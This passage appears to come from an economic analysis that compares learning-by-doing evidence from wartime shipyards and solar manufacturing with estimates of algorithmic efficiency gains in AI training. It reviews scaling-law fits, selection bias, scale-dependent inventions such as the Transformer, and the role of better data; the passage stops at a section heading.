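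Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, re-examined the question using records from Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first Liberty ship took 1.73 million labour hours and its last about 475,000. The 1965 study had measured a yard's equipment by counting its building berths, a number that hardly changed. But Calship kept adding cranes, welding equipment and prefabrication buildings, and the initial berths and their supporting facilities made up only about a third of its total investment. Cumulative output rose as the yard added equipment, so it was a good proxy for that equipment.

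The yard was also unfinished when work on the ships began. Thompson attributed the entire 45% fall in labour hours over the first twenty ships to the completion of the yard. After he accounted for later investment, employment and other factors, only 5% of the reduction in hours remained unexplained on average. He concluded that learning by doing explained almost none of the reduction.

One objection is that managers may have learned from experience which machines to buy. Thompson replied that the main investments followed unexpected increases in orders. On 16 January 1942, for instance, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships and the government approved $2.8 million for new facilities.

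Thompson's statistics have a more serious weakness. To correct for errors in his figures on capital, he estimated capital partly from cumulative output and the date. If experience did save labour, he would therefore have attributed some of the saving to machines. He also acknowledged using "creative guesswork" to estimate working equipment from spending approvals. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), the published article, makes the milder claim that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital. That still matters for the World War II study, because new machinery could account for part of the large experience effect in its labour data.

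Some of the apparent improvement also came from lower quality. More than 10% of the Liberty fleet fractured, partly because yards paid workers for speed, and the ships built with the least labour were the most likely to fracture. But Thompson estimates that the expected loss from fractures never exceeded 3% of the labour needed for the first ships, which is too little to explain the fall in hours.

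Learning by doing is nonetheless real. At a car plant studied by Levitt, List and Syverson, defects per car fell by more than 80% in eight weeks and much more slowly after that, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. A second shift started seven weeks after the first, and its workers had spent only a week watching their colleagues. They avoided the high initial defect rate, so the plant could pass on what it had learned to people with almost no experience of their own.

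Manufacturers can also lose what they have learned. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that a commercial aircraft maker's costs fitted a model in which experience loses value over time and only some of it carries over to the next generation of aircraft. Costs therefore did not simply decline with cumulative production, and a running total that counts old and recent effort equally would be misleading in such an industry.

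Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied why the cost of solar modules fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Since the 1970s, costs had fallen by about 20% for each doubling of cumulative capacity. Nordhaus's formula can produce nearly the same figure with no learning at all, so the researchers built an equation for a module's cost from factors including the price and quantity of silicon, the share of sunlight the module converts to electricity, the size of the factory and the fraction of modules that are usable.

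They first calculated how much each change contributed, allowing for the fact that many happened at once. The share of sunlight that modules converted rose from 8% to 15.2%, which accounted for almost a quarter of the decline in cost. They then traced the changes to research, learning by doing or economies of scale. Public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period. After 2001 economies of scale became almost as important, while learning by doing played a smaller part. A typical factory's annual output of modules rose almost 200-fold between 1980 and 2012. Given the model's scaling factor, that cuts factory costs such as labour, electricity and depreciation by about three-quarters per module.

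Kavlak and colleagues also concluded that policies to expand the solar market had helped lower costs, mainly by encouraging private research and larger factories. This resembles what happened at the chemical company, where expected sales led to research and research lowered costs. It gives some support to replacing production with research in Wright's law. But the solar study only attributes one historical cost decline to its causes, and does not estimate how much faster costs would have fallen if research had suddenly increased tenfold.

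### From a shipyard to an AI laboratory

Wartime factories mostly made copies of a fixed design. Boeing built 6,981 B-17 bombers at one plant, all but 134 of them after settling the basic design. AI researchers are trying to change the design, so process research at the chemical company is a closer comparison than assembly-line work. Two of the main reasons costs fell, larger factories and faster assembly, also have little to do with discovering a better training method.

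Calship's first year may be more relevant. The yard could hire workers faster than it could install cranes, so early ships took far more labour. A senior shipping official told Congress in 1942 that a new yard needed about a year to "get really producing". If AI systems suddenly gave an AI company the equivalent of many more researchers, it might likewise have to wait for the computing hardware to test their ideas, so a tenfold increase in one input would not necessarily be a tenfold increase in research effort.

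The wartime time trend also doesn't directly imply that AI progress tracks elapsed time. Lafond and colleagues measured experience separately for each product or branch, so improvements that began elsewhere would show up as the effect of time. If a steelmaker's research produced a better alloy, a truck factory's costs would fall without any extra effort of its own, but across the whole economy the improvement would still depend on effort. The researchers added total war production to their regressions to detect such spillovers and found no consistent effect, but the measure was crude.

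For AI, it therefore matters whose research Q counts. A single company can benefit from ideas that other laboratories publish, and in its own records the resulting progress will appear to come from the passage of time. If AI automated research at every laboratory at once, those outside ideas would also arrive faster. A time trend estimated from one company's past would then underestimate progress, even if it had been accurate for years.

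## Measured gains in the efficiency of AI training

Researchers have estimated A, the accumulated gain in training efficiency, in two main ways. One is to choose a test score and record how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. The other is to fit a formula to data from many models, with a term for each model's date to capture any differences in performance that compute and data don't explain. Both methods estimate the gain per year without including research effort as a variable.

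### Holding the score fixed

Hernandez and Brown trained image-recognition networks from public code and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to match AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach that score. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year.

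The gains came in bursts. In OpenAI's list of record holders, no network improved on the 2014 record until April 2017, and then the record nearly doubled in less than three months. The rate of improvement also differed by task. Translation from English to French took 61 times less compute after three years, and the board game Go took 8 times less after one year, although a single research group did the work on Go.

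Small choices in the set-up also affected the measured gain. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The choice of target score can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old design can reach it with a bit more compute, while a hard target makes them look like the only source of progress, because an old design might never reach it. They found that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold depending on the target, although Hernandez and Brown got similar doubling times (16 and 17 months) at two levels of accuracy.

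### A scaling law with a date in it

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to many image classifiers, predicting accuracy from compute, data and year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, compared with the 1.7-fold gain Hernandez and Brown found using the same photographs.

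In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models. These models learn by predicting text, and their loss measures how bad the predictions are. Loss falls in a regular way as developers make a model larger and give it more data, a pattern known as a scaling law. Ho and colleagues added the date:

L = E + (a/N^p)·e^(−u(Y−Y₀)) + (b/D^q)·e^(−v(Y−Y₀))

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training data, Y is the publication year and Y₀ is a reference year. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants to estimate.

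Without the two exponential terms, this is an ordinary scaling law. With them, each passing year reduces the error just as extra parameters and data would. One year multiplies the model's effective size by e^(u/p) and its effective data by e^(v/q). Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows, with N and D held fixed, at the rate

g = u/p + v/q

This is g in the time law. The formula assumes that progress depends on calendar time, so no result from it could favour the cumulative-effort law.

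Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which later writers usually round to 3. They also tried around 90 variants of the formula. Some that let the exponents p and q change over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred version, so the data couldn't determine how the formula should depend on the date.

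A smooth exponential trend also obscures large gains from single inventions. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, saved as much compute as almost two years of average progress. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no two models in their data show even a 10,000-fold gain.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore ends up in the estimate of progress.

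### Estimates since 2025

The three estimates above are now mostly of historical interest because they cover only the period before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Newer estimates are higher.

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the fixed-score method again in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He grouped language models by capability and fitted a line to the decline in training compute over time within each group. The median decline was 16-fold a year, well below the 60-fold in the title. According to MIRI's summary, he forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. One objection was that the result was due to a few models, such as Grok, that had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher replied that groups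 without those models still showed declines of 16-fold to 26-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve a problem with the tests. AI models outgrow most tests within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with the formula

score = σ(s·(c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, s sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

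To turn capability into efficiency, they assumed that

c = k·ln F + h

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute, and h stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within one generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, h rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

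This figure depends heavily on k. The three LLaMA generations on their own give gains of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, with confidence intervals that range from no gain to 50-fold. The same paper also reports several other methods, all applied to data from the same collection.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models, tracking the most capable | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
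| k from all models, tracking the most efficient | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| k from model families, including distilled models | 5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| k from model families, tracking the most capable (main method) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from model families, tracking the most efficient | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Lines through models of similar capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

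(Distilled models are trained on a larger model's outputs.) The estimates that take k from all models are probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so these estimates attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The direct comparisons can be much further off. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month of progress would imply a gain of 5^12 a year, or over 200 million-fold.

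In a 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed this work and gave a best guess that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He described the estimate as rough. He was also uneasy that this rate implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better data, and methods that save more compute in larger models, account for much of the measured gain.

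Lower figures remain in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the older training estimates with one of 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of using openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: a halving every 8 months from a fitted formula, about 4-fold a year from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3-fold a year from prices for using models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they measure different things.

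### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's title refers to catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. Frontier progress is an increase in the best capability of any model. If a new method saved the same share of compute at every level of capability, one number would describe both, but in practice they can differ a lot.

Later models may look efficient partly because of distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. The developer of the world's best model has no better model to distill, so distillation can reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without producing new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but companies often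 don't disclose this. Later models may also look efficient because their developers tuned them to popular tests.

Fixed-score trends also err in the opposite direction, because they start only when a model first reaches the score and so miss the advance that made this possible. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, an early system that learned to play video games. Scaling it up to match AlphaGo, which beat top professionals at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. A trend that starts with AlphaGo omits that reduction in compute.

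*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. Over the period it studied, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared improvements account for about a fifth of the combined gain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, and more than half of that, about 0.3 units, would have come with training compute held fixed. The estimates differ partly because the 7.5-fold figure excludes methods private to one developer, which changed the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold.

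Frontier progress is more relevant than catch-up progress to what would happen if AI took over AI research. The leading laboratory would have nobody to copy, so a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year could greatly overstate its rate of progress.

### Gains after pretraining

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and developers reward good results. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. The later estimates use test scores, which reflect some of the benefit of post-training, but they can't measure its efficiency properly because companies publish little about how much compute it uses.

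Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), his data show almost the same loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had about the same loss, but their scores were further apart, at 127 and 142.5.

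Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well before post-training, as measured by perplexity (another way of expressing loss), scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores of all open-weight reasoning models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the recent improvement may have come from something other than better text prediction, most likely post-training. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' private models.

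Neither result gives a compute-equivalent gain, because reinforcement learning uses compute of its own. If a company uses ten times as much compute for post-training and the model improves, the improvement may have come from scale alone. Epoch AI lists a few direct estimates, but they are weak. Early reasoning models gave a gain equivalent to about 10 times more compute on some tests, but that was a single jump and doesn't give a yearly rate. Anthropic has suggested a 3-fold yearly gain from post-training without explaining how it got the number.

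### Has progress sped up?

Put in order of publication, the main estimates seem to show a sharp acceleration.

| Source | Models | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 (historical) | Image classifiers | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (historical) | Image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (historical) | Language models, pretraining only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
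| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Language models, catch-up | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast of 20-fold) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, many tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI (Ho), 2026 | Language models, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Most of the rise in these estimates could easily be an effect of method. Ho, Denain and colleagues got estimates ranging from 2.7-fold to 20-fold from one dataset, a spread almost as wide as that between the earliest and highest estimates in this table. Their lowest figure matches the 2024 estimate. The tasks used to measure progress also changed, from recognising photographs to predicting text and then to passing tests of reasoning and coding, and the later estimates include some post-training.

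A fairer check is to apply one method to different periods. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 by allowing the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the change whichever year they chose, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

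There is better evidence that capability itself has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found this acceleration, at nearly the same size, but their procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on a set of programming tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The timing of the reported acceleration fits the arrival of reasoning models, which also use more compute to answer each question, so faster growth in capability doesn't by itself show that training efficiency grew faster. All of these figures predate early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster, according to Cotra and Denain's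 *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).

If yearly gains in training efficiency did rise from 3-fold to 10-fold, a time law with a constant g would be wrong, but the cumulative-effort law would also have difficulty explaining the increase. In the earlier illustration, efficiency triples each time total research doubles, and total research has been doubling yearly. Suppose yearly research effort now grows 2.4-fold a year, which is about how fast *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI laboratories' staff has grown since ChatGPT. Efficiency would rise 3.3-fold in the first year, and the yearly gain would slowly approach 4-fold. For efficiency to rise 10-fold a year, total research would have to grow about 4.3-fold a year.

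A roughly steady efficiency trend alongside rapidly growing staff numbers wouldn't count against the cumulative-effort law either. In the example, faster growth in effort raises the yearly gain only from 3-fold to 4-fold, and none of the methods above could reliably detect that difference.

### When better laboratories use less data

Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed in their formula that every laboratory had equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can badly distort the result.

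Suppose two laboratories release models in the same year. One has methods that get four times as much out of each piece of data, but it uses a quarter as much data, so both models reach the same loss. An analyst who knows only the dates and the amounts of data will see no benefit from using four times as much data and conclude that data hardly matters. When loss falls over the years as datasets grow, the analyst will attribute nearly all of the improvement to the date and overestimate algorithmic progress. If the laboratory with better methods had used more data instead, the analyst would have overestimated the effect of data and underestimated algorithmic progress.

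To work out the size of the error, Whitfill simplified the formula by leaving out model size and the unavoidable loss E:

ln L = ln b − q·ln D − v·(Y−Y₀) − q·ε

Here ε is how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of that year's average, which the analyst can't see. The true rate of progress is g = v/q. Let n be the growth rate of datasets, and let c be the average change in ε for each unit of ln D above what is normal for the year. Whitfill's result for large samples then simplifies to

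estimated q = q·(1 + c)

estimated g = (g − n·c)/(1 + c)

If g is 0.45 and n is 1, a c of 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.16, and a c of −0.25 gives 0.93. Whitfill's simulation produced almost the same numbers. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, set true progress at 45% a year, generated values of ε, and ran 1,000 simulations for each strength of correlation between ε and data. Progress appeared to be 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

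The direction of the real bias is uncertain. Companies with good algorithms may also be good at collecting data, which would make the estimates too low. Companies with better algorithms may instead win with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a larger one, which would make the estimates too high.

As evidence of an overestimate, Whitfill cited experiments with fixed algorithms that put q at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since g is v divided by q, he suggested as a first pass that progress might be overstated ninefold. Applied to the whole rate, that correction would reduce estimated progress from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year. Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

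A ninefold correction is probably too large, though. The experiments used a formula that includes E, but Ho and colleagues' preferred fit leaves it out. Total loss falls by a smaller percentage than its avoidable part does, so leaving out E makes q smaller even without selection bias.

Whitfill's own result also suggests that selection bias, though it may be substantial, can't explain the whole gap in q. For selection bias to shrink q from 0.37 to 0.04, c would have to be about −0.89. Datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so n is about 0.92. With those values and an estimated rate of about 1, the formula for g gives a true rate of about −0.7. That would mean algorithms got only half as much out of their data each year as the year before, which is absurd.

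The same problem affects almost every estimate that relies on models that companies chose to build, because companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill's main suggested remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

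## Experiments that retrain old and new models

Researchers can train old and new designs themselves and choose how much compute each one gets, which avoids the selection bias that Whitfill described. Such experiments have produced a third possible explanation for measured progress, besides elapsed time and cumulative research. Some inventions save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so efficiency may have risen largely because developers kept making their runs bigger.

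### Two scaling curves with different slopes

On logarithmic scales, the avoidable part of a model's loss falls along a roughly straight line as training compute grows. Suppose an older design follows

L − E = a·C^(−x)

and a newer design follows

L − E = b·C^(−y)

where C is training compute, E is the unavoidable loss, and x and y are the slopes of the lines. If the slopes are equal, the newer design saves the same factor of compute in every run, however large, and the improvement is scale-independent. If y is larger than x, the improvement is scale-dependent. Setting the two losses equal then gives

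compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^z, with z = y/x − 1

where C is the compute that the newer design uses. With x = 0.10 and y = 0.12, for example, z is 0.2. A design that saves 3-fold at 10^18 FLOP then saves 48-fold at 10^24 FLOP, although nobody has changed it.

A gain that grows with training compute can look just like a stream of new inventions. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a z of 0.2 makes the gain grow by 33% a year. An analyst who compares each year's largest model with the old design will see steady exponential progress and may credit it to the date or to research. Sahal's algebra applies here too, because training compute, cumulative research and the calendar have all advanced together, so each will appear to explain the gains.

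### What the Transformer saved

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They began with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time. They put older components back into a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model needed with each one to reach a loss of 5.3.

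Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving and simplifying the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range reduced it by a factor of nearly 2. Results from different learning rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

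The gains also overlapped. If they had multiplied, undoing four of these changes at once would have reduced efficiency 3.55-fold, but the actual reduction was only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T, which would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Multiplying the published gains of many separate methods is therefore likely to overstate their combined effect.

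The researchers then trained models of different sizes, up to a Transformer with 29 million parameters. They compared modern Transformers with older-style ones, and both with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a standard design for language models before 2017. Both kinds of Transformer improved with scale at nearly the same rate. LSTMs improved more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage over them grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold over the range of the experiments.

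A second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running an experiment, how much efficiency developers lose by following the earlier advice. The loss is small at the scales Kaplan's team tested and grows in larger runs.

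The estimates changed considerably when the researchers revised the paper. The rows for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations to the typical compute of notable models in those years.

| Compute-equivalent gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Transformer over LSTM, about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26-fold | 29-fold |
| Transformer over LSTM, 2017 compute | 91-fold | 77-fold |
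| LSTM to Transformer scaled by the 2020 advice, 2023 compute | 725-fold | 352-fold |
| Change to Chinchilla's balance, 2023 compute | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Total, 2023 compute | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold |

In the revised version, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. That total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain.

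Progress looks much slower at a fixed level of compute. The first version of the paper put the gain over an LSTM at 21,400-fold by 2025 in the largest runs. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought. That reduces yearly progress from about 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold, and even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers. The first version's own discussion gives 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP, so the gain at fixed compute is very uncertain, but both figures are far below 21,400.

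Whether models show any progress in efficiency can depend on the baseline. In one comparison, a series of modern Transformers shares one design and differs only in how much compute each model uses. By the first version's estimates, their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a slightly simpler Transformer.

### From small experiments to large models

All the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the estimates for 2023 concern runs of about 10^22 FLOP. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Over that distance, a small error in the slope has a large effect. A gain that grows with compute as C^0.35 rises 56-fold over five orders of magnitude, while one that grows as C^0.25 rises only 18-fold. The revision shows this sensitivity, since it halved the total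 for 2023 even though the gains measured in small models went up slightly.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In one of their tests, dropping a standard technique for training LSTMs reduced the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Another adjustment of that size at larger scales could narrow the gap. Earlier studies disagree about whether a new design usually changes the slope. Several found little change, but one on speech recognition also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs.

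The Chinchilla estimate assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022 and then switched, but for many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers used.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least in small models. The 88% share is much less certain. It is a share of the pretraining improvements up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, and these exclude post-training and most improvements in data.

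### Mixture of experts and reinforcement learning

In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have more parameters without using more compute on each word. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from this design as 2-fold at every scale, based on published comparisons. Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains, which grow with scale. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

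These two figures are inconsistent, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale, but they have the same direction. Replacing 2-fold with 7-fold in the revised decomposition would raise the 2023 total from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold, much closer to Ho and colleagues' trend. It would also raise the scale-dependent share to about 97%.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence is only suggestive. A model learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and a very small model may almost never solve a hard problem. Forethought notes that small models also plateau at a much lower level than large ones. But researchers don't have a curve relating compute to the gain from reinforcement learning, like the one they have for pretraining. They would also have to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of everything done earlier to develop the model, including the choice of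 data.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every model on text from the same web collection, so their experiments couldn't detect any benefit from better data. Based on other studies, they judged that better data might have improved efficiency by up to 3-fold, but they considered this too uncertain to include in the revised total. One large comparison found that most common web datasets were within 3-fold of one another in efficiency, although it reported a 10-fold gain for its own dataset.

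Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has nearly the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages with little filtering. Qwen3's developers added large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, much of it similar to the tasks in standard tests. Companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and two of the main suppliers of such data each had revenue of around $1 billion.

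Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements of his own. He did propose a simple test, which is to train an old and a new design on both old and new data, with compute fixed, and see whether the new design or the new data helps more.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Comparing losses is unfair when models learned from different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Over the six years, newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

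Changing the recipe and the data together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. That is less than the 44-fold that multiplying their separate gains would give, so the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between design changes may also occur between designs and data. In test scores, however, the two effects looked mostly independent, since simply adding them accounted for 88% of the variation.

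The ranking could change for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, whereas a large model can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers of a large model have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a paper that found unfiltered text to work best with enough compute. Filtering would then be a scale-dependent method whose gain shrinks as training runs grow.

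For newer recipes, the bias probably runs the other way. Many design changes matter because they keep very large runs from failing, and Patel and Han's models were too small to benefit. The choice of tests and datasets also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and program code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests consist mainly of ordinary English prose.

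The data explanation therefore fits small-scale pretraining well, but it can't yet account for the full trend. The combined gain of 1.57-fold a year is far below the 2.7-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, and further below more recent estimates. Better data may also help more at larger scale, since a better dataset can make the scaling curve steeper.

### Whose compute made the data?

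Distillation and synthetic text complicate the measurement because some of the compute behind a model is spent on a different model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^25 FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the two perform equally well, efficiency has improved 33-fold when only the smaller model's training is counted. Adding the large model's training brings the total to slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, so by that measure efficiency has not improved.

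Neither method of accounting is right in every case. If the company trains ten small models from the same large one, each one's share of the large model's training compute is 10^24 FLOP, and the gain is about 8-fold. The gain depends on how often developers reuse the large model as well as on how good the method is. Distillation doesn't explain all of the fast estimates, since some deliberately exclude distilled models. In Epoch AI's overview, Ho is unsure whether either better data or scale-dependence is enough to explain the full trend.

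### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that larger training runs have not driven most of the recent gains. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, that many had used far less, and that people often overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the count includes post-training.

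These figures imply that earlier estimates of efficiency gains are too low if analysts overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones. And if the best models improved while training runs barely grew, something other than scale must explain the improvement. Epoch AI had already noted in its overview that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data the more likely reason.

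But a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence about growth in training compute. A company could have made its runs 90 times larger, going from 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and stayed below the ceiling. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's post suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

The figures also do not contradict the Transformer experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold gain for the 2023 runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP is nearly 800 times larger, so any scale-dependent method already has a large effect at that size. Their account also ends before reasoning models, for which much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

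Whether algorithms "dominated" also depends on how one divides the joint effect of algorithms and scale. Suppose a company adopts a method that reduces the compute needed 2-fold at its old scale and 4-fold in a run ten times larger. If it then trains the larger run, effective compute rises 40-fold. The algorithmic contribution is a factor of 4 when measured at the new scale and a factor of 2 when measured at the old one. Under either convention, the total doesn't show whether finding the method took years or a large number of researchers.

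### Scale-dependence and the two laws

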